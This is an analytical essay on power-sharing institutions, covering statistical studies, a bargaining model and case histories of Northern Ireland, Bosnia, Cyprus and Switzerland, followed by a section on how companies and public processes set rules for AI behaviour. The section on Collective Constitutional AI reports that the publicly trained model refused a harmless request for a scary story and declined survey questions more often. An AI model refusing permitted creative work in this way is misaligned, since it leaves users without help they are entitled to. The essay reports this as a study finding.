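Findings on dispersive power-sharing are hard to reconcile. Graham and colleagues found that it endangers post-war democracies. Bormann and colleagues found weak signs that it reduces ethnic conflict by giving more people regional self-government. Roeder counted eleven ethnically defined federations in modern history, of which only four were still united in 2005. But governments tend to create such federations where groups already want to leave, and a unitary state might have broken up sooner.

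Timing could explain some of the disagreement between studies. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues (2015) found that autonomy reduced the risk of war only if the government granted it before any violence. But Sambanis reports that when he, Nils-Christian Bormann and Mark Toukan corrected some of the data, autonomy granted before a war was associated with a higher risk of renewed fighting. Including a group in central government was associated with a lower risk, whether the group was included before or after the war.

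Their results also suggest that autonomy after a war was riskier where an outside state had backed the rebels, perhaps because rebels with a foreign sponsor can keep asking for more. Because corrections to the data can reverse a result, it is too early to recommend regional autonomy or warn against it. The evidence against taking autonomy away is better. In a study of self-determination movements from 1945 to 2012, Micha Germann and Sambanis found that groups that had lost autonomy were more likely to enter both peaceful and violent conflict with the state.

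### Why governments share power

Nearly all of these studies face reverse causation, because governments share power when they expect trouble. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, sorted months in each country by the forecast risk of violence. Comprehensive power-sharing agreements were extremely rare in low-risk months, but in the riskiest tenth of months the chance of one rose to almost 0.5 percent a month.

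This pattern makes power-sharing look worse than it is. If a government instead keeps out the groups it most fears, its partners will be the harmless ones, and power-sharing will look better than it is. Wucherpfennig puts both possibilities into one model. A government and a rival ethnic group compete for control of the state, which is worth 1 in total. The group's decision depends on four quantities:

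- *p*, its chance of winning a war
- *c*, what the war would cost it
- *x*, the share of power the government offers
- Ω (omega), how credible the offer is, from 0 for a worthless promise to 1 for a certain one

The government moves first and excludes the group or offers it the share. The group then fights or stays peaceful. Fighting is worth *p* − *c* on average. An excluded group gets nothing from peace, so it fights if *p* − *c* is above zero. An included group gets Ω*x* from peace, so it stays peaceful if Ω*x* is at least *p* − *c*.

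Suppose the group has a 40 percent chance of winning, war would reduce the value of fighting by 0.1, and the government offers half of all power. Fighting is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The offer is worth 0.5 × Ω, where Ω is the promise's credibility, so Ω has to reach 0.6 for the group to accept. If Ω is only 0.5, the offer is worth 0.25 and the group goes to war. If the promise were certain, a share of 0.3 would be enough.

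The next table varies only the group's strength, with the cost fixed at 0.1 for both sides, the offer at 0.5 and credibility at 0.6.

| Chance of winning | Value of fighting | If excluded | If offered a share | Government's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | Stays peaceful | Stays peaceful | Excludes | Peace |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | Fights | Stays peaceful | Shares | Peace |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | Fights | Fights | Excludes | War |

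With the middle group, the government keeps 0.7 if it shares power and expects 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it fights, so it shares. But a government with many potential challengers may want to look tough. If a tough reputation is worth 0.3, fighting yields 0.8, and the government chooses war over a deal that the group would have accepted.

The table also shows where the two biases come from. Power-sharing looks less effective than it is because groups like the middle one would fight if excluded, while many excluded groups are too weak to fight. Groups like the last one would fight even if included, so their wars make exclusion look more dangerous than it is.

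Gates and Strøm (2007), in *Power-sharing, Agency and Civil Conflict*, had already argued that power-sharing works best when the two sides are evenly matched and war would be very destructive, and that it may increase the risk of war otherwise. Wucherpfennig adds that stronger institutions can make it work between unequal sides. A group with a 55 percent chance of winning would reject the offer in the table, but it would accept if credibility rose to 0.9. Courts and legislatures that can make a government keep its promises raise credibility, and peacekeepers might too. This may be part of the reason constraining rules do well in the studies by Gates and by Graham, since such rules could make a promise of inclusion more credible.

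### Fitting the model to data

Wucherpfennig tested the model on 29,734 observations from 1946 to 2017, each covering one of 853 ethnic groups in a single year. Groups shared power in 10,644 of these observations, and 221 conflicts broke out. He measured a group's strength by its population relative to that of the groups in government, the cost of war mainly by income per person, and credibility by a seven-point rating of the limits on a country's executive. He then estimated the government's choice and the group's response together, allowing unmeasured factors to affect both.

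Governments behaved much as the model predicts. They seldom shared power with weak groups. Where institutions were strong, larger groups were more likely to be in government. Where institutions were weak, governments most often included groups about equal to them in size, and less often included much larger ones.

Wucherpfennig found that power-sharing reduced conflict. The effect was statistically significant, and an ordinary regression understated it by almost 20 percent. It also held for the groups that shared power and for groups that had fought before.

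That correction is modest, so ignoring reverse causation may not have distorted older results of this kind very much. But the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about the order of moves and the statistical errors, because Wucherpfennig had no outside factor to separate cause from effect. Population is a crude measure of strength, since a small group with a foreign sponsor can be far more dangerous than others of its size. He also had to use population to measure the size of the government's offer. A bloodless coup that breaks up a coalition counts as peace in his data. *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?*, a 2022 book that Wucherpfennig wrote with Lars-Erik Cederman and Simon Hug, reports the same conclusion from the same kind of model, so it adds little independent support.

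Two studies tried instrumental variables instead. Melani Cammett and Edmund Malesky (2012) examined 53 cases of power-sharing after civil wars. They found that closed-list proportional elections, in which voters choose a party but not individual candidates, made countries more stable. They used neighboring countries' electoral systems as an instrument for proportional elections, since such systems tend to spread across borders. But refugees, weapons and fighters also cross borders, so a neighbor's politics could affect the peace in other ways. Their sample also includes only countries that had reached a settlement. Still, their study comes closest in this group to testing consensus democracy as Lijphart defines it, because it covers an electoral system and not just guaranteed posts.

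Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Cederman (2016) studied 167 ethnic groups in former colonies, using differences between British and French rule that affected which groups were in government at independence. Their results also suggest that simple comparisons understate how much inclusion promotes peace. But the usual doubt about colonial history as an instrument applies here too, and evidence from the time of independence may be a poor guide for a country writing a constitution today. Sambanis concludes that cross-country research has no valid instrument and so can't identify the causal effect of power-sharing. He is right that none of these studies settles the matter, but the formal model and the colonial comparison have different weaknesses, so their agreement is still some evidence that simple comparisons understate the effect of inclusion.

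### Violence before and after an agreement

Mueller and Rauh compared each country with its own recent past. They combined monthly counts of deaths from political violence in more than 170 countries with 440 power-sharing agreements from 1989 to 2020. Seventy-three of the agreements were comprehensive, meaning the parties tried to settle the main issues of the conflict in one deal.

On average, violence was 8 percent less frequent and 18 percent less intense in the six months after an agreement than in the six months before. For comprehensive agreements, the figures were 10 and 30 percent, but they cover twelve months on either side, so the two sets aren't quite comparable. The table uses the same periods for both sets of figures and converts the estimates for deaths from logarithms to percentages, which gives 20 percent instead of the rounded 18.

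| Period on either side | All agreements: months with violence | All agreements: deaths | Comprehensive: months with violence | Comprehensive: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.1 points lower | 20% lower | 5.0 points lower | 31% lower |
| 12 months | 4.7 points lower | 13% lower | 7.7 points lower | 31% lower |
| 18 months | 3.4 points lower | 7% lower | 8.4 points lower | 33% lower |

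The effect of the average agreement fades quickly, and only its six-month estimates are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The effect of comprehensive agreements seems to last, and all their estimates are significant at that level except the fall in violent months over the shortest period. One reason the average effect fades is that many of the 440 agreements were steps in a continuing negotiation. The parties replaced more than half of them within ten months, whereas close to 90 percent of comprehensive agreements were still in force after ten months. Neither kind reliably ends violence, and almost 90 percent of power-sharing agreements did not end it completely.

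Agreements often follow a surge in fighting, and a surge may die down without any agreement. Mueller and Rauh tested for this with a machine-learning system that forecasts violence a year ahead. As countries approached an agreement, the system increasingly underestimated the violence to come. Once the forecast period began to include the agreement, the errors changed direction sharply. Past violence and news did not predict the decline, which makes it less likely that the fighting was fading anyway.

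Armed groups may also fight harder just before a deal to improve their bargaining position, which would exaggerate the drop in fighting afterwards. The results for comprehensive agreements hardly changed when Mueller and Rauh ignored the three months before each signing, or when they controlled for peacekeepers. But the estimates also include the effect of any foreign aid or diplomatic pressure that arrived in the same month as the agreement.

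Their long-term figures are weaker evidence. About 80 percent of countries still had some violence when a comprehensive agreement began, compared with about 30 percent where the agreement had lasted ten years. But agreements tend to last where the fighting stops. Countries that went back to war and abandoned their agreements drop out of the comparison, so we can infer little from the figure about a new agreement's chances.

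It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from sharing power. All comprehensive agreements also deal with the army or police, close to 90 percent with human rights and equality, and nearly 70 percent with reform of the courts. When Mueller and Rauh compared changes in violence with changes in countries' institutions, better access to justice and a more impartial public administration had some of the strongest links to lower violence, while a more equal distribution of political power had no clear link. They advise peacemakers to put justice and basic services ahead of elections. Their results fit Gates and colleagues' finding that constraints matter most. But courts and public offices are much easier to run once the fighting has stopped, so peace may be producing some of the better institutions.

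## Case histories of power-sharing governments

Averages across dozens of countries don't show what happens inside a power-sharing government when its members can't agree. Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cyprus and Switzerland differ most in how easily one group can block a decision and in what happens by default when one does.

### Northern Ireland

The Belfast Agreement of 1998, also called the Good Friday Agreement, set up a government in Northern Ireland that unionists and nationalists must share. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. The First Minister and deputy First Minister, in practice one from each side, hold a joint office with equal powers. If one resigns, the other loses office too.

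Most votes in the Northern Ireland Assembly need only a simple majority. Budgets and some other decisions need cross-community support. Among members voting, this means either a majority overall and of both unionists and nationalists, or 60 percent overall and 40 percent of each side. The original *Northern Ireland Act 1998* also let any thirty members extend this requirement to any other vote by signing a "petition of concern".

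The joint office has caused more disruption than the petition, because a party entitled to one of the two posts can stop the whole executive by leaving its post empty.

| Period without an executive | What led to it | Who governed instead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Unionists threatened to leave after police alleged that the IRA, the main republican armed group, was spying at the Assembly | British ministers |
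| January 2017 to January 2020 | The deputy First Minister, from the nationalist party Sinn Féin, resigned over a mismanaged green-energy scheme | Civil servants, while the UK Parliament passed budgets and a few laws |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | The First Minister, from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), resigned over post-Brexit trade rules | Caretaker ministers, then civil servants |

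These periods add up to more than nine years, about a third of the time since the first executive took office in December 1999. After the 2022 election, the DUP held 25 of the 90 seats, or 28 percent, and kept every other party out of government.

When Northern Ireland had no executive, civil servants could keep services running but couldn't take major political decisions. In January 2024 more than 100,000 public employees went on strike after the UK government made money for their pay depend on the executive's return. The absence of an executive could also hurt a party that had relied on a veto. In 2015 the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage by 53 to 52, but the DUP blocked it with a petition of concern. The UK Parliament legalised it in 2019, while there was no executive.

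The record on violence is much better. The conflict killed about 3,500 people in the thirty years before the agreement, or more than a hundred a year. Political violence killed roughly 160 in the twenty years after it, or about eight a year. Power-sharing doesn't account for the whole fall, because the main armed groups declared ceasefires in 1994 and killings had already dropped by 1998. Large-scale violence also didn't return when the executive collapsed. Police reform, disarmament and the early release of prisoners may have done more to keep the peace than having both sides in the cabinet. But nationalists would have been very unlikely to sign an agreement that left them in permanent opposition.

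In 1998, simple majority rule would have given unionists control of the first Northern Ireland Assembly, since they won 58 of its 108 seats. In 2022, unionists won 37 seats, nationalists 35 and parties aligned with neither side 18, so no bloc can now form a majority alone. Majority rule would therefore be less dangerous today, although it is now unionists who have reason to fear it. *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (Emerson, 2026), a column about three unionist parties blocking a change to the age of criminal responsibility, describes this shift.

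### The petition of concern and the missing budget

The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* reported that members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, which sits at Stormont, used the petition sixty times in one year. These counts exaggerate how many laws the petition stopped, because most of the sixty concerned one welfare bill. The Assembly's *additional info on petitions of concern* (2013) shows the same pattern in earlier years, when almost half of the petitions against legislation concerned two bills. *Petitions of Concern*, another briefing for the Assembly, describes blocking legislation as more serious than petitioning against motions with no immediate legal effect, but much less frequent.

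A bigger problem is that members don't have to show that a proposal would harm their community. The 1998 agreement envisaged a special committee to check whether the disputed measure respected equality and human rights. *Petition of Concern* (2018), by the Belfast human rights group CAJ, argues that the Assembly never implemented this check as the agreement requires. Thirty members could therefore sign a petition to block a measure they merely disliked.

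Northern Ireland's parties agreed in 2020 to use the petition of concern only as a last resort, according to the UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. Under the amended *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, thirty members must sign the petition and then confirm it after a fourteen-day waiting period.

In November 2026 the DUP and the smaller Ulster Unionist Party used a petition of concern against a bill requiring a staffing plan for schools that teach in Irish. According to Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*, 43 of the 73 members present supported the bill, enough to pass it under majority rule, but it failed for lack of cross-community support. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the Ulster Unionist leader objected to the cost and to duplication of existing work, while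 the DUP's leader linked the petition to Sinn Féin's conduct in a dispute over a Protestant parade. Cost and duplication are reasons to vote against a bill, but they don't justify letting a minority override the majority.

Two weeks earlier, the Assembly had passed a bill on school-holiday meal payments by 49 votes to 24, although the DUP education minister called it fiscally reckless. Power-sharing in Northern Ireland does not require both sides to approve every law.

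Northern Ireland's executive can also deadlock while it is sitting. Seven months into the 2026–27 financial year, it had not agreed a budget. *A choice, not a crisis* (Fealty, 2026) mainly blames the Sinn Féin finance minister, who wanted a better funding deal from London first. Without a budget, the law limits departments to 95 percent of the previous year's spending (4ni, *Executive's Budget Failure Hits New Low As Five Per Cent Cut Looms*, 2026). The think tank Pivotal estimates shortfalls of about £250 million in education and £800 million in health, and says about 40 percent of planned social homes are stalled (The Irish Times, *Stormont failure to agree budget is 'catastrophic' for public services*, 2026). *Economic growth in Northern Ireland* (2026), by the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee, a committee of British MPs, also reports delays to infrastructure, skills programs and planning.

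Power-sharing is not to blame for all of this. Fealty puts the value of accepting London's terms at about £631 million this year, which is less than Pivotal's two shortfalls combined, so a gap would probably remain under any decision rule. Every party in the executive also signed a letter calling the funding insufficient, so neither community is simply vetoing the other. But the incentives are still poor. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026) reports that the UK's Northern Ireland Secretary has warned he may have to set the budget himself, which would let local parties avoid blame for its cuts. Ministers in Northern Ireland also face no penalty comparable to the one Fealty points to in Ireland, where the government fell the night parliament rejected a budget in 1982.

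Several politicians now want to weaken the veto over the executive. The Irish prime minister planned to discuss removing it with his British counterpart (The Irish Times, *Martin to raise North parties’ blocking veto at Burnham meeting*, 2026). Sinn Féin says that no party should be able to block an executive (4ni, *Sinn Féin To Press Stormont Reforms In Talks*, 2026). The nationalist SDLP would offer a vacant top post to the next eligible party (4ni, *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate*, 2026). That would keep both communities in office without letting one party shut down the government. But in 2022 the next unionist party had only nine seats, and many unionists might not have accepted its leader as their representative.

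### Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia has more vetoes than Northern Ireland and had a far deadlier war, which killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. The Dayton peace agreement divided the country into two largely self-governing "entities", the mostly Serb Republika Srpska and the mostly Bosniak and Croat Federation. There are three main ways to block a law in the national parliament:

- **Entity voting.** A bill needs a majority that includes at least a third of the votes from each entity. If it falls short and mediation fails, it can still pass unless two thirds of one entity's members oppose it. In the lower house, ten of the fourteen members from Republika Srpska can therefore defeat a bill that the other 32 members support.
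- **Vital national interest.** The upper house, the House of Peoples, has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates. Three delegates from one group can declare that a proposal harms their people's vital interest, and it then needs a majority within all three groups. As the Parliamentary Assembly of BiH's *Vital national interest* explains, an objection from another group sends the dispute to a joint commission. If the commission fails, the Constitutional Court reviews it.
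- **Absence.** The House of Peoples needs at least three delegates from each group to hold a valid session, so three people can stop business by staying away.

Members have used entity voting far more than the vital-interest veto. A study by the constitutional lawyer Kasim Trnka and colleagues covered about 530 bills from 1997 to 2007. Roughly half failed, more than half of them because of entity voting. In *Of veto players and entity-voting*, Bahtić-Kunrath (2018) found that delegates from both entities used this veto on bills from 2006 to 2010. She considers entity voting an important reason for the country's attachment to the status quo. In the same four years, delegates invoked the vital-interest veto only once, and the Constitutional Court ruled that the proposal did not violate any vital interest.

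One explanation is that people use a veto less when a court may ask them to justify it. Bosnia's three-member presidency has a similar check, since two thirds of the relevant regional assembly must confirm an outvoted member's veto. Avaz's *No majority for Dodik's veto in RSNA* reports that the Serb leader Milorad Dodik failed to get that majority for his vetoes of five decisions. But delegates may also have ignored the vital-interest veto because entity voting was easier. If Bosnia abolished entity voting, they might invoke vital interests much more often.

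When politicians can't agree on a new law, the existing one usually stays in force, but sometimes there isn't one. In 2013 the rules for issuing personal identity numbers lapsed because politicians disagreed over whether the numbers should follow entity boundaries. Newborns then had no number and couldn't get passports, and protests began when a seriously ill baby couldn't travel abroad for treatment.

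Bosnia also has an outside fallback, the High Representative, an international official who has been able to impose laws and dismiss politicians since 1997. Holders of the post used these powers hundreds of times. In 1998 one imposed common license plates, which made travel safer because plates no longer revealed where drivers came from. An outsider who can pass necessary but unpopular laws is useful, but gives local leaders less reason to pass them themselves.

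Deadlock persists in 2026. FENA's *BiH PA House of Peoples session ends as some delegates abstain* (2026) reports that some delegates did not vote on any of the 85 items on the June agenda. The governing coalition had broken up the year before, but the Office of the High Representative (OHR 2025) found that its ministers were difficult to replace because of how power was distributed in parliament and the government. OHR's *69th report of the high representative* adds that Republika Srpska has been unwilling to appoint judges to the Constitutional Court, which is especially worrying because that court settles disputes over vital interests. There has been some progress too. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) welcomed Republika Srpska's decision to annul laws from 2023 to 2025 that the court had ruled unconstitutional.

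Even so, Bosnia has not returned to war since 1995, partly because of foreign troops. A NATO-led force of about 60,000 enforced the agreement at first, and a smaller European force remains. Majority rule would have made many laws easier to pass, but using it for the biggest questions was dangerous. In 1992 voters approved independence by a huge majority in a referendum that most Serbs boycotted, and full-scale war began within weeks. Serb leaders had already been preparing for war, so the vote was not the only cause. But they would almost certainly have rejected a peace agreement that let the other groups outvote them, though weaker vetoes were probably possible in 1995.

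The vetoes are hard to weaken later because the people who hold them must consent. In an earlier resolution, PACE criticised the excessive use of entity voting and the vague definition of vital interests. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that Bosnia discriminated against Jews and Roma by excluding them from the presidency, yet more than fifteen years later the constitution still excluded them.

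### Cyprus, 1960–63

Cyprus is the standard example of the danger of strong vetoes. Its power-sharing government lasted just over three years. Most Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece, while many Turkish Cypriots had wanted partition. The 1960 constitution ruled out both. It required a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, and let each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defense and security.

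Country Studies' *1960 Constitution* describes a parliament with 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, whereas a split proportional to population would have been 40 to 10. Ordinary laws needed a simple majority, but taxes, changes to the electoral law and laws on town councils needed a majority of each community's members. Eight Turkish Cypriot members, or 16 percent of the house, could therefore block a tax that everyone else supported.

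The first serious disputes were about the army and the town councils. The vice-president vetoed a plan for mixed army units, and the president, Archbishop Makarios, then declined to create an army at all. Without an agreement, the state had no army, and both communities trained their own armed groups. The constitution also promised separate Greek and Turkish councils in the five largest towns, but Makarios refused to set them up. Turkish Cypriot legislators responded by blocking tax laws, and no fallback rule kept the old taxes legally in force.

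The constitution did provide an arbiter, a court whose president had to come from another country. In April 1963 the court struck down both sides' unilateral measures on the town councils, and its German president resigned soon afterwards. That November, Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. According to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, they would have removed the vetoes, the separate majorities and most of the Turkish Cypriots' other special rights. Turkey rejected them on 16 December, and fighting began five days later. Turkish Cypriots soon stopped taking part in the government, and the Greek Cypriots ran it alone.

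Scholars still disagree about whether the rules or the leaders caused the collapse. According to UNFICYP, the UN peacekeeping mission, Makarios argued that the constitution was creating friction and driving the two communities apart. Papastylianos, in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, says that scholars tend to blame the constitution's design and the way outside powers imposed it. He accepts that both contributed but argues that the way officials understood their own roles did too. Erkem, in *Ethnic Nationalism and Consociational Democracy in Cyprus*, emphasises ethnic rivalry and the two communities' lack of a shared loyalty.

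The governments involved blame each other, and neither of their histories is neutral. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution* quotes a 1987 British parliamentary report which held that Greek Cypriot leaders inspired or connived at much of the violence. The Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question* says that Turkish Cypriot leaders were following Turkey's policy of partition.

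The rules clearly made matters worse, because they let a quarrel about town councils become a crisis over taxes. But they were probably not the main cause. Leaders on both sides wanted something other than the state they were running, and had little to lose if it failed. Papastylianos, in *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963*, stresses that the Greek Cypriot revolt before independence had aimed at union with Greece. Greek Cypriots made up four fifths of the population, so under majority rule they could have pursued that aim without facing an internal veto. Turkey would very likely have resisted, so majority rule might have started the fighting sooner.

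### Switzerland

Switzerland has shared power for longer than the other three combined, with much weaker vetoes. The language groups have no veto over ordinary laws, and the cabinet decides by majority if its members can't agree. The strongest pressure to compromise comes from the referendum. Anyone who collects 50,000 signatures (less than 1 percent of the electorate) within 100 days can force a national vote on a new federal law, which is decided by a simple majority of voters.

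The referendum helped create Switzerland's shared cabinet. After a brief civil war in 1847, the victorious Radicals (liberals who were mostly Protestant) held all seven cabinet seats for more than forty years. The constitution of 1874 introduced the referendum on ordinary laws, and the excluded Catholic conservatives used it to defeat one government bill after another. In 1891 the Radicals gave them a seat in the cabinet. Parliament admitted the farmers' party in 1929 and the Social Democrats in 1943, and a formula for dividing the seats among these four parties followed in 1959.

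The threat of a referendum also influences Swiss laws long before a vote. The government consults cantons, parties, unions and business groups on its drafts, and takes most seriously the groups that could win a referendum. Opponents challenge fewer than one in ten eligible laws, and voters reject about four in ten of the laws challenged.

When Swiss voters reject a law, the old one stays in force, the cabinet remains in office and parliament can try again. In 2021, voters narrowly rejected a climate law with new levies on fuel and flights, and two years later 59 percent approved another that relied more on subsidies. But compromise can be slow. Voters rejected major pension reforms in 2004 and 2017 before narrowly accepting one in 2022.

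In Switzerland, a party that walks out can't bring down the government. In 2007 parliament refused to re-elect the leading minister of the Swiss People's Party, the country's largest, and chose another member of the party instead. The party disowned its ministers and went into opposition, but all seven cabinet seats stayed filled, and the party returned to the cabinet about a year later. In Northern Ireland, a similar walkout would have left the region without an executive.

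The Radicals governed Switzerland alone from 1848 to 1891 without another civil war, which suggests that peace didn't depend on sharing the cabinet. But the Catholic cantons kept wide powers over their own affairs, which made losing at the national level less threatening. Language and religion also divide the Swiss along different lines, so people who lose one vote may be on the winning side of the next.

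Swiss power-sharing protects organised minorities better than weak ones. In 2009, 57.5 percent of voters and most cantons approved a ban on building minarets, although the cabinet and parliament opposed it. Muslims were about 5 percent of the population and had no canton or major party of their own. The referendum let the majority impose the ban, which a veto for religious minorities would have stopped. Swiss men also denied women the national vote in a 1959 referendum, and women did not win it until 1971.

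### Learning from famous cases

Case histories are good evidence about mechanisms. Records of votes and resignations are enough, without a regression, to show that a DUP petition stopped a school bill and that lapsed rules left Bosnian babies without passports. The order of events can also reveal an effect that an average would miss, as when Swiss conservatives blocked laws and then gained a cabinet seat.

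Four countries are too few to show what power-sharing usually does. Their histories also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one rule. Two governments were willing to cooperate over Northern Ireland, Bosnia had foreign troops, and rival outside powers had claims on Cyprus's future. Judgments about what majority rule would have done are informed guesses, most reliable where a majority had already voted for a particular bill.

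The best-known cases are also unrepresentative. Scholars and journalists write about Cyprus and Bosnia because things went badly there, and less about places like South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province of Italy. South Tyrol has guaranteed its language groups shares of public jobs since the 1970s and has had little political violence since the 1980s. Switzerland is well known because things went well, so adding it doesn't make the sample representative.

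Majority rule has also had well-known failures. In 1956 Sri Lanka's parliament made Sinhala the only official language by an ordinary majority vote, over the protests of the Tamil minority, and a civil war between the state and Tamil separatists began in 1983. Someone who studied only Sri Lanka would probably blame ethnic conflict on the absence of vetoes, the opposite of what they would probably conclude from Cyprus alone.

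## Consensus-style rules for AI behavior

AI systems have no comparable case histories, because the companies that develop them write the behavior rules themselves. The companies consult the public to varying degrees and then decide what to do with the answers.

### Who decides now

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a division of power in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, outside developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within what remains.

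Some rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are more binding than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that "root-level" rules, the most binding kind, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, and guidelines are weak defaults that context can override.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the current version in January 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* calls it the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. People outside the company and several Claude models contributed to it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sought feedback from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also draws on a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, which asked what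 they wanted from AI but did not let them vote on any rule.

Neither company's arrangement is majoritarian or consensual, since nobody outside the company has a binding vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects that under Claude's constitution "Anthropic decides", and that the document's thoroughness makes it seem to settle questions the public should still be debating. The first point is correct, but the second is more doubtful, because a detailed public document also gives critics something specific to attack.

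### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried letting members of the public write a constitution for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI and recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. On Polis, an online platform, participants proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275.

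Software then sorted the participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups, one almost twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second. Suppose the first group is exactly twice as large as the second. A statement with 95 percent support in the first group and 50 percent in the second has 80 percent support overall, and so does a statement with 80 percent support in each. But the first statement scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, and the second statement scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

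The researchers kept the 95 highest-scoring statements, to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. This produced a cut-off of 0.723, which didn't reflect any view about how much agreement a rule needs. The score multiplies the two groups' shares of support, and neither share can be above 1, so a statement needed at least 72 percent support in both groups to be included. That is stricter than a two-thirds vote or a majority in each group. The same cut-off would be stricter with more groups. If support is equal in every group, two groups need 85 percent each to reach 0.723, and five need almost 94 percent.

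The formula penalises any statement that one group dislikes, so it is unfair to describe this process as a kind of rule by the majority, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) does. But majority rule is a reasonable worry for minorities whose votes don't form a separate cluster. The researchers chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so the results don't show what Muslim or disabled participants, for example, thought of the constitution.

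Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, and the two did about equally well at language and mathematics. Participants had agreed on impartiality, and on survey questions about politics, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to answer.

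A popular principle can have unintended effects. One public principle favored the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked both models for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other wrote one. People who agreed that AI shouldn't be scary were probably not thinking about horror fiction. *C3AI*, a 2025 paper on designing such constitutions, notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

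The experiment doesn't show whether selecting statements across groups worked better than a simple majority vote would have, because the comparison was with Anthropic's constitution. The two methods might have selected much the same statements. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by about 75 percentage points, and the voting rule matters little when nearly everyone agrees. It mattered more for two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were excluded because neither had enough support across the groups. The researchers have published the anonymised votes, so anyone could select a second constitution by simple majority and compare the two.

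### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach changes how a model learns from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With a single reward model, a large group's preferences dominate because that group supplies most of the comparisons.

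*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single reward model must misrepresent a distinctive group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η). ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and η is the group's share of the population. If two groups are equally distinctive, this minimum error is almost twice as large for a group with 5 percent of the population as for one with 50 percent.

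Their alternative sorts people into groups by their preferences and trains a separate reward model for each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favor. The table shows what percentage of each trained model's answers beat the original model's for three pairs of groups. Group B is the smaller one when the sizes differ.

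| Training method | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, A ten times larger | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| Worst-off group's reward | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

The new method raised group B's results by 10 to 15 points over a single reward that group A dominates, without lowering group A's results. The gain for B was only 2 to 8 points over a single reward trained on equal groups. These figures are rough because the test used just fifty instructions. The minorities were also simulated, since GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played the people with different preferences and then judged the answers.

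Helping the minority doesn't hurt the majority when both groups can have what they want. In a smaller experiment, 80 percent of simulated users wanted cheerful film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones, and a review can be both. The choice is harder when preferences conflict. Suppose one answer gives a reward of 9 to 95 percent of users and 4 to the other 5 percent, while a second answer gives 5 to everyone. Maximising the worst-off group's reward means choosing the second answer, which cuts the average reward from 8.75 to 5.

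It is also hard to know which group is worst off. The reward models learn only from comparisons, so adding 10 points to every score in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged while making that group look better off. Someone has to choose a common scale for the groups, and that choice can determine whom the training helps.

### An AI mediator

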